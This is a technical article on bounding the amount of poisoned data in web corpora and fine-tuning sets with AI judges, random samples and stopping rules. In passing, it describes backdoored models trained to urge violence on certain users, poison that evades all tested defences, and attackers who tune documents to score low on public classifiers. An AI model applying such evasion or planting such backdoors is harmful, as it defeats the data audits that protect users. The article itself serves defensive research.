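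The curator can estimate the judge's recall on known kinds of attack by planting poisoned examples, but would have to repeat the test whenever the judge changed. When Dobi and colleagues compared several models and prompts on one Pinterest policy, recall ranged from 14 percentage points below a single human reviewer's to 4 points above it.

#### Putting limits on the judge's errors

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, explicitly build such assumptions into the estimate. Their method uses a few human labels and many from a judge to estimate how often a language model's answers fail. It finds the combination of failure rate, judge recall and judge false-flag rate that best fits all the labels, with the judge's error rates restricted to stated limits.

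The limits reduce random variation but can introduce bias. If the curator fixes the judge's error rates at wrong values, collecting more data won't remove the bias. With few human labels, the gain in precision can outweigh the bias. Shen and colleagues also show that when failures are rare, an error in the false-flag rate biases the result more than an equal error in recall.

They tested the method on toxic comments and on unsafe answers from a chatbot. It reduced the mean squared error, which combines bias and random variation, by up to about 9% compared with methods that set no limits. A version that set separate limits for different levels of judge confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

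The researchers calculate the limits from the human labels, so users don't have to guess them. The limits are the ends of the range that contains the middle 75% of plausible values. This works only if the human labels include some failures. In the web corpus, 1,000 labels would almost certainly include no poison, so they would provide no information about recall. The calculation starts by assuming that every recall from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The labels would not change that assumption, so the limits would be 12.5% and 87.5%, which exclude the judge's true recall of 90%.

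The lower limit on recall would also make the bound much tighter. If recall is at least 12.5% and reviewers have confirmed 225 poisoned documents, at most 1,575 remain, compared with a bound of 299,000 from the random sample. The whole improvement would come from a default setting, but because the method's limits are stated, a critic could at least see that and ask for evidence that recall is above 12.5%.

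### How well AI reviewers recognise poison

Evidence about real AI judges is mixed. For the most promising test, Lamerton and Roger (*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, 2026) trained models to behave normally except with users whose extreme views favoured a particular politician. The models encouraged those users to act on their views, including by violence.

The researchers mixed the poisoned conversations in three proportions with ordinary ones from WildChat, a collection of real chats. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, rated 100 random conversations from each mix on a scale of 1 to 5 for how concerning they were.

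| Poisoned share of the mix | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

At every proportion, a conversation with the top rating was far more likely to be poisoned than one chosen at random. Reading the data also worked much better than questioning the trained models. Even auditors who knew which politician to ask about got models trained on these mixes to reveal the behaviour at most 3.3% of the time.

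These counts are tiny, though, so the exact 95% confidence interval for one out of three is about 1% to 91%. Lamerton and Roger report precision but not recall. On average, 100 random conversations from each of the three mixes would contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned ones respectively, so the top rating probably caught fewer than half of them.

Each mix also had two false alarms, or about 2% of the clean conversations. At that rate, a fine-tuning set of 10,000 records would have about 200 false alarms, which people could check in four hours. The web corpus would have two million, which would take 20 working years to check.

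The poison in this test was also easy to recognise, because it showed an assistant encouraging extreme acts. Egler and colleagues chose attacks whose records each looked harmless on their own, and their auditing agent missed more than 40% of these attacks. Some poison may be undetectable to anyone reading the data, human or AI. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned fine-tuning data that survived all 11 data-level defences tested.

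An AI reviewer is still worth using to screen a fine-tuning set. If crudely poisoned records make up a few percent of the set, even a reviewer with mediocre recall will probably flag some of them, and one confirmed example is enough to start an investigation.

### Attackers who earn low scores

The model in the fraud experiment missed 39 transactions even though no one was trying to fool it. A poisoner may be able to evade screening much more often. If the curator uses a public classifier or language model, the poisoner can run drafts through the same one and publish only those it scores as harmless.

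The judge would not flag such documents, and a weighted sample would be less likely to include them. Suppose the attacker's 250 documents in the web corpus score so low that each has a hundredth of the average chance of selection. A weighted sample of 1,000 documents would then have a 1 in 40,000 chance of containing any of them, compared with 1 in 400 for a simple random sample.

The weighted estimate would still be unbiased. If reviewers found one of the documents, it would count as ten million, and this rare overestimate would balance all the samples that contained none. But the curator draws only one sample, and almost every possible sample would give an estimate of zero.

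A valid upper bound would reveal the weakness, because it has to allow for poison among the documents least likely to be selected. If each document in a large part of the corpus had a hundredth of the average chance of selection, finding no poison in a sample of 1,000 would still be consistent with up to about 30 million poisoned documents in that part.

The curator can fix this by choosing part of the sample without regard to scores. If 500 of the 1,000 reviews go to a simple random sample of the whole corpus, a low score can at most halve a document's chance of selection. If those 500 reviews are all clean, the upper bound from them is again about 597,000 documents, but the attacker can't raise it by lowering the scores further. The curator can use the other 500 reviews on the documents the judge scores as most suspicious, where they are most likely to catch a careless attacker.

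## When reviewing may stop

A 95% bound from a random sample normally requires the curator to decide how much to read before seeing any results. But reviewers usually read until they stop finding anything, or they test, fix the filter and test again. Lawyers have long disagreed about when such a review may end, and so have researchers who write systematic reviews, which try to gather every published study on a question and often use the same kind of ranking software as lawyers.

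Legal discovery and systematic reviews have different goals. A litigant that must hand over 80% of the relevant documents gains nothing by giving its opponent 90%. For systematic reviews, *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* gives at least 95% recall as the usual benchmark. It also reports that 57 of 96 reviews that used software to exclude unread records did not state their stopping rule.

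*Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* says the field has not agreed on when it is safe to stop. Many of the reported savings come from old datasets where researchers already knew the ideal stopping point, which a reviewer with a new dataset doesn't know.

### Three families of rules

Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, divide stopping rules into heuristic, interventional and sample-based ones.

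A heuristic rule uses only the labels from the review itself. In one common version, software gives reviewers the highest-ranked documents in batches of 200, and they stop when a batch contains 20 or fewer relevant ones. At that point they are reading at least ten documents for each relevant one, which a lawyer can argue is out of proportion to the needs of the case. Another version waits for three more batches before stopping. Yang and colleagues tested this version on 45 topics in a collection of about 161,000 news articles, and it found 67% of the relevant documents on average.

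Interventional rules change what people read, so that the review itself yields an estimate. Max Callaghan and Finn Müller-Hansen proposed one, called CMH, in which reviewers switch from ranked to random reading near the end. Suppose reviewers have found 190 relevant documents, 10,000 remain unread, and the target is 95% recall. If recall were below 95%, more than 200 documents would be relevant in total, so at least 11 of them would be unread. A random sample of about 2,400 unread documents would have less than a 5% chance of missing them all. If reviewers read that many and find nothing relevant, they can stop.

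AutoStop, which Li and Kanoulas (2020) describe in *When to Stop Reviewing in Technology-Assisted Reviews*, instead samples throughout the review. It is more likely to select highly ranked documents and corrects the estimate for this. Both methods require reading some documents that are less likely to be relevant, and AutoStop also needs software that lets the user change how documents are selected.

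A sample-based rule uses a separate random sample that people label first and hide from the main review. In Cormack and Grossman's target rule, people sample documents until they have found ten relevant ones, and the main review ends once it has found the same ten. A review that had found only 70% of all relevant documents would have found all ten with probability 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. The sample provides a guarantee that the batch rule can't, but at a prevalence of 1%, people have to label about 1,000 extra documents.

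### How to certify a stopping point

Under the target rule, one document that the software ranks very low can greatly prolong a review. Many practitioners avoid this by allowing some misses, but *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) shows that this stops reviews too early on average. For example, if the hidden sample contains 30 relevant documents and the target is 80% recall, reviewers using this method stop as soon as they have found 24 of them.

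In their example, every document in a large collection is relevant. The target is 50% recall and the sample has ten documents, so the review stops at the fifth sampled document. The ten sampled documents divide the reading order into 11 gaps of equal average length. The fifth comes at the end of the fifth gap, so average recall at the stopping point is only 5/11, or about 45%.

Checking a confidence interval after every batch has the same flaw. A 95% interval is reliable when the stopping point is chosen beforehand. If reviewers instead keep checking and stop the first time the interval looks good enough, they are more likely to stop when chance has made the sample look better than the data it came from.

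Lewis and colleagues avoid this by estimating a position in the reading order. If the review continued to the end, each relevant document would have a position in that order, and recall would reach 80% at the 0.8 quantile of those positions. That quantile is fixed but unknown, and a relevant document chosen at random has an 80% chance of coming at or before it.

If the sample contains r relevant documents, the number that come before this position therefore follows a binomial distribution. Before the review starts, the team chooses the smallest j for which:

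**P(fewer than j of r documents come before the 80% point) ≥ 0.95**

Reviewers stop when they reach the jth relevant document from the sample. If the sample contains 30 relevant documents, j is 28. The chance of finding 28 or more of them before recall reaches 80% is 4.4%, so stopping at the 28th gives at least 95% confidence that recall has reached 80%. Stopping at the 27th would raise the chance of error to 12%. Because j is fixed in advance, reviewers can check their progress as often as they like.

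| Relevant documents in the sample | Number the review must find | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% |
| 30 | 28 | 93% |
| 129 | 111 | 86% |
| 457 | 380 | 83% |

A larger sample takes more labeling but lets the main review stop closer to its target. The last relevant documents tend to be far apart in the ranking, so each extra point of recall takes more reviews than the one before. Lewis and colleagues tested the rule on nine topics from the news collection, drawing 100 samples of each size. On one topic, the highest total number of reviews was 14 times as large when the sample had 14 relevant documents as when it had 30. On another, the highest total with 14 was 152,324 reviews, nearly the number of documents in the whole collection.

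The exception was a topic with a prevalence of 0.24%. Finding each relevant document for the sample took about 410 reviews, and the smallest sample required the least reviewing.

A curator could use the same rule to choose how many of a classifier's most suspicious documents to remove. They would move the cutoff down the ranking until the documents above it included the jth poisoned document from a random sample. But if 100 of the 10,000 fine-tuning records were poisoned, finding even 14 at random would take about 1,400 reviews.

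### Predicting what remains from the rate of finds

Stevenson and Bin-Hezam (2023), in *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes*, object that sample-based rules don't use the fact that relevant documents become rarer further down any reasonable ranking. As a result, these rules often make people read more documents than necessary.

Reviewers can decide when to stop by using a counting process, a statistical model of how often events occur. They read the top-ranked documents, and a program fits a curve to the rate at which relevant documents appear. The program extends the curve through the unread documents to estimate how many relevant ones remain. If the reviewers have probably found enough, they stop. Otherwise, they read more and the program fits the curve again.

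In *Combining Counting Processes and Classification Improves a Stopping Rule* (2023), Bin-Hezam and Stevenson also train a classifier on the documents already read, then fit the curve to the human labels at the top of the ranking and the classifier's predictions for the rest. On 685,592 emails from the energy company Enron, with a target of 90% recall, this reduced the share people had to read from 42.5% to 8.8%. Average recall was 97%, and every topic reached the target. On the news collection, the share fell from 19.3% to 3.8%, but two of the 45 topics missed the target.

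The classifier needs a correction because it has few relevant examples to learn from. Without the correction, average recall on the Enron emails fell to 79% and every topic missed the 90% target. A curator looking for poisoned data could have far fewer relevant examples than the Enron topics had.

A larger comparison was much less favourable to counting processes. *Don't Stop Me Now, 'Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening* (Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues, 2026) simulated 223 screenings of 81 datasets and tested 15 stopping methods. The counting-process version without a classifier missed an 80% recall target in 58% of runs. The two studies used different rankings, and Repke and colleagues adapted some of the methods, so the results aren't directly comparable.

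In early experiments, Repke and colleagues often saw relevant documents stop turning up and then start appearing again. They suspect that the software had exhausted one cluster of relevant documents before finding another. Most stopping rules ended the review during the pause. A curator who has removed one family of poisoned pages could also stop too early if a second family looks nothing like the first.

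CMH was the only method that always met its target. It also tended to stop later than necessary, finding 98% of relevant documents on average when the target was 80%. Repke and colleagues ran it on ranked documents, treating the most recently reviewed ones as a random sample, which is safe only while the ranking does no worse than chance. Müller-Hansen, who helped invent CMH, co-wrote the study. The study also excluded datasets with very few relevant documents, so it provides little evidence about finding documents as rare as poison.

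### The case for stopping when finds dry up

Defenders of heuristic rules can argue that a guarantee often takes more work than it is worth. An investigator working alone to find a few important documents can't spend weeks labelling a random sample just to decide when to stop. Heuristic rules also work with any software, and *Strategizing AI utilization for psychological literature screening* gives this as one reason for their popularity.

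On a topic where 0.21% of documents were relevant, Yang and colleagues found that a sample would take about 9,400 reviews to include 20 relevant documents and about 23,400 to include 50. Stopping based on these samples came within one batch of the best stopping point for all but the highest recall target, but the total review effort was usually higher than with a heuristic rule.

The better heuristics also require much less reading than the simple batch rule. The knee method is based on the bend where finds begin to slow. Once reviewers have found 150 relevant documents, they stop when the rate of finds before the bend is at least six times the rate after it. With a 70% target, the knee method required on average 2.4 times the minimum possible reading, compared with 5.2 times for the patient batch rule. These figures include the extra reading needed when a rule stopped too early.

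Another defence of stopping early is that people usually review documents to answer a question, so they can stop once they have the answer. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026) test this in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, using reviews of medical tests. One of their rules stops when the 95% interval for a test's accuracy lies entirely above or below a chosen threshold. Across 135 outcomes, it led to the same conclusion as using the full evidence 97% of the time for false positives and 93% for sensitivity. Reviewers read only 15% and 26% of the documents, respectively, and found less than half of the relevant ones.

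These arguments work when the missing documents wouldn't change the answer, and a curator can't assume that about poison. Long gaps between finds are also common. In *When to stop reviewing*, Kempny, Annac and colleagues (2026) ran 35,000 simulated screenings of five datasets. In one screening, the gap between two relevant studies was 61% of the dataset. They also describe an earlier team that had 35,353 records to screen and stopped after 100 irrelevant ones in a row. The team later found more relevant studies among the records it had excluded.

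### Testing, fixing and testing again

A curator who finds poison in a random sample may keep revising and resampling until a sample is clean, as Roitblat advised lawyers to do. Lewis and colleagues describe a version in which lawyers also reuse each failed sample as training data.

If the changes don't help and the poisoned share stays at the limit, each fresh sample has a 5% chance of a false pass. The chance of at least one false pass is about 23% with five samples (1 − 0.95⁵) and about 40% with ten.

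That is the worst case. If the poisoned share were twice the limit, each sample would pass only about 0.25% of the time, and at least one of five samples would pass about 1.2% of the time. Repeated testing is most likely to wrongly approve a corpus whose poisoned share is only slightly above the limit.

Reusing the same sample is much worse. Suppose 500,000 documents in the web corpus are poisoned, and a random sample of 1,000 includes five of them. The curator blocks the five sites they came from, which removes 10,000 poisoned documents. The sample now contains no poison, so the usual formula gives an upper bound of 299,000, but 490,000 remain. A fresh sample of 1,000 would contain no poison only about 0.7% of the time.

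The reused sample passes because the curator wrote the rules to remove the poison in it. A classifier trained on the sample can have the same problem, less obviously, if it learns details of those five documents that other poison doesn't share. Trying many score thresholds on one sample and keeping the best also favours a threshold that happens to suit that sample.

The simplest solution is to keep some reviews for a final test. A curator could use 300 of the 1,000 reviews to improve the filter, freeze it, and then have people read 700 fresh documents. If all 700 are clean, the upper bound for the web corpus is about 427,000 poisoned documents instead of 299,000. For the fine-tuning set, it rises from 28 records to about 40. The curator can choose the first 300 in any way and look at them as often as necessary, but can run the final test only once.

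### Planning for more than one look

#### Dimm's multi-stage test

Dimm designed a test that can stop early without increasing the chance of error. Reviewers draw a random sample from the whole collection until it contains 25 relevant documents, then count how many of those the search found. If the result isn't clear, they enlarge the same sample to 50 relevant documents, and so on. These are the limits for deciding whether recall is above or below about 75%:

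| Relevant documents in the sample | Fail if the search found | Pass if the search found |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14 or fewer | 24 or more |
| 50 | 32 or fewer | 43 or more |
| 100 | 69 or fewer | 82 or more |
| 200 | 145 or fewer | 156 or more |
| 400 | 300 or fewer | 301 or more |

Dimm calculated the limits together so that, over all five stages, a search with less than 70% recall has at most a 2.5% chance of passing and one with more than 80% recall has at most a 2.5% chance of failing. On average, the test needs about 50 relevant documents if recall is 90% and 272 if it is 75%.

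A team can't also use the test's sample to estimate recall in the usual way. The test is more likely to stop early with a pass when the sample is unusually favourable, so the estimate would be too high.

The test covers several looks at one frozen screen. If the screen fails and the curator changes it, the next test is a new one with its own chance of a false pass.

#### Dividing the chance of error

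A curator who expects to change the filter can divide the permitted 5% among the rounds. Suppose the limit on the poisoned share is 0.3%. One test at 5% requires 998 clean reviews. Five planned rounds at 1% each require 1,533 clean reviews per round, although a failed round can end at its first poisoned document.

The number of rounds doesn't have to be fixed. The curator can allow a 2.5% chance of error in the first round and halve that allowance in each later round, which keeps the total below 5% however many rounds there are. The first round needs 1,228 clean reviews, and each later round needs about 231 more than the one before.

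If all the rounds have to share 1,000 reviews, though, a clean round gives a much weaker bound than a single clean sample of 1,000.

#### E-values

*Prediction-Powered E-Values* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) describes a way to test a claim so that the result is valid whenever the curator stops reviewing. An e-value is a non-negative number, calculated from the data, that averages at most 1 if the claim is true, so a large value is evidence against the claim.

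It can help to think of the e-value as money in a betting game. The curator starts with $1 and bets against the claim that at least a share m of the accepted set is poisoned. After each random document, the money is multiplied by one of these amounts:

**clean document: 1 + b × m ÷ (1 − m)**

**poisoned document: 1 − b**

Here b is the fraction of the money at risk. If the poisoned share is m or more, the bets break even or lose on average, so the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The curator can therefore check the money after every document and reject the claim that the share is m or more as soon as the money reaches $20.

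If m is 0.3% and the curator bets everything each time, the money reaches $20 after 998 clean documents, the same number an accept-on-zero test requires. A curator who has found nothing can therefore keep reading and update the bound after each document without any correction. But one poisoned document reduces the money to zero, and the test can't recover.

Betting half the money each time is slower, but finding a poisoned document doesn't lose all of it. Reaching $20 takes 1,993 clean documents, plus about 461 more for each poisoned document found. After 1,000 clean reviews, the upper bound on poisoned documents in the web corpus would be about 596,000, twice the bound from a fixed sample.

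A curator can keep the evidence gathered so far when the filter changes, as long as no change increases the share being tested. To ensure this, the curator keeps drawing fresh documents from the original accepted set and changes the filter only by adding removals. A sampled document that the new filter removes counts as clean. If the curator finds three poisoned documents along the way, they would need about 3,376 clean documents before stopping, no matter how many times the filter changes.

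Csillag and colleagues also replace some human labels with model predictions, but a curator looking for rare poison would still have to deal with clean examples wrongly flagged as poisoned.

### When almost no poison turns up

Most of these rules depend on finding examples, so they fail when poison is very rare. The table shows how much reading they would take for a collection of 100 million documents with 250 poisoned, and for one of 10,000 records with 20 poisoned.

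| Rule | 100 million documents | 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Patient batch rule, if it finds nothing | 800 | 800 |
| CMH, if it finds nothing | 95 million | 9,500 |
| Lewis and colleagues' rule, smallest sample for 80% recall | About 5.6 million | About 6,700 |
| Dimm's test, first stage only | About 10 million | Impossible, since it needs 25 poisoned records |

The batch rule requires little reading because it stops almost immediately, but it doesn't limit how much poison could remain in the unread documents. If reviewers have found no poison, CMH would require them to read 95% of the collection, because even one remaining poisoned document would make recall zero and so must be ruled out. Counting processes fit a curve to the poisoned documents found, so they can't be used when reviewers have found none.

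A curator can still use Dimm's test with planted poison, because the plants provide the known examples. The test would be most useful when people do part of the screening and each plant takes up their time. Dimm's strictest published version tests for recall of about 90%. It passes a screen that catches all of the first 25 plants and fails one that catches 20 or fewer. The result would apply only to poison that is as easy to catch as the plants.

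E-values and an accept-on-zero test with a divided error allowance can both be used even when reviewers have found no poisoned documents, because they bound the poisoned share directly instead of estimating recall. But neither makes a small sample more informative. To rule out 250 poisoned documents in the web corpus, even a curator who bets everything would need to review about 1.2 million documents and find none poisoned.

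Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, offer a rule that works without finds and also considers cost. Reviewers continue only while:

**chance that the next document settles the question × value of knowing the answer > cost of reading it**

Suppose the curator thinks there is a 50% chance that the web corpus contains an attack of 250 documents. A wrong decision to use or reject the corpus would cost $10 million more than the right one, and each review costs $1. The next random document has a 1.25 in a million chance of being poisoned, and knowing whether there is an attack would be worth $5 million, half the cost of a wrong decision. Multiplying the two gives $6.25 for the left side, so reviewing should continue. Each clean document lowers the estimated chance of an attack. After about 555,000 clean documents, that chance reaches 20%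 and the left side falls to $1, the cost of a review.

In tests on patent searches and medical reviews, this approach generally produced better results than recall targets once the researchers counted costs and benefits. But it gives no upper bound, and the decision to stop can reverse with the curator's assumptions. If a wrong decision cost $1 million instead of $10 million, the left side would start at about 63 cents and the curator would stop before reading anything. The same would happen at $10 million if the curator initially put the chance of an attack at 10% instead of 50%.
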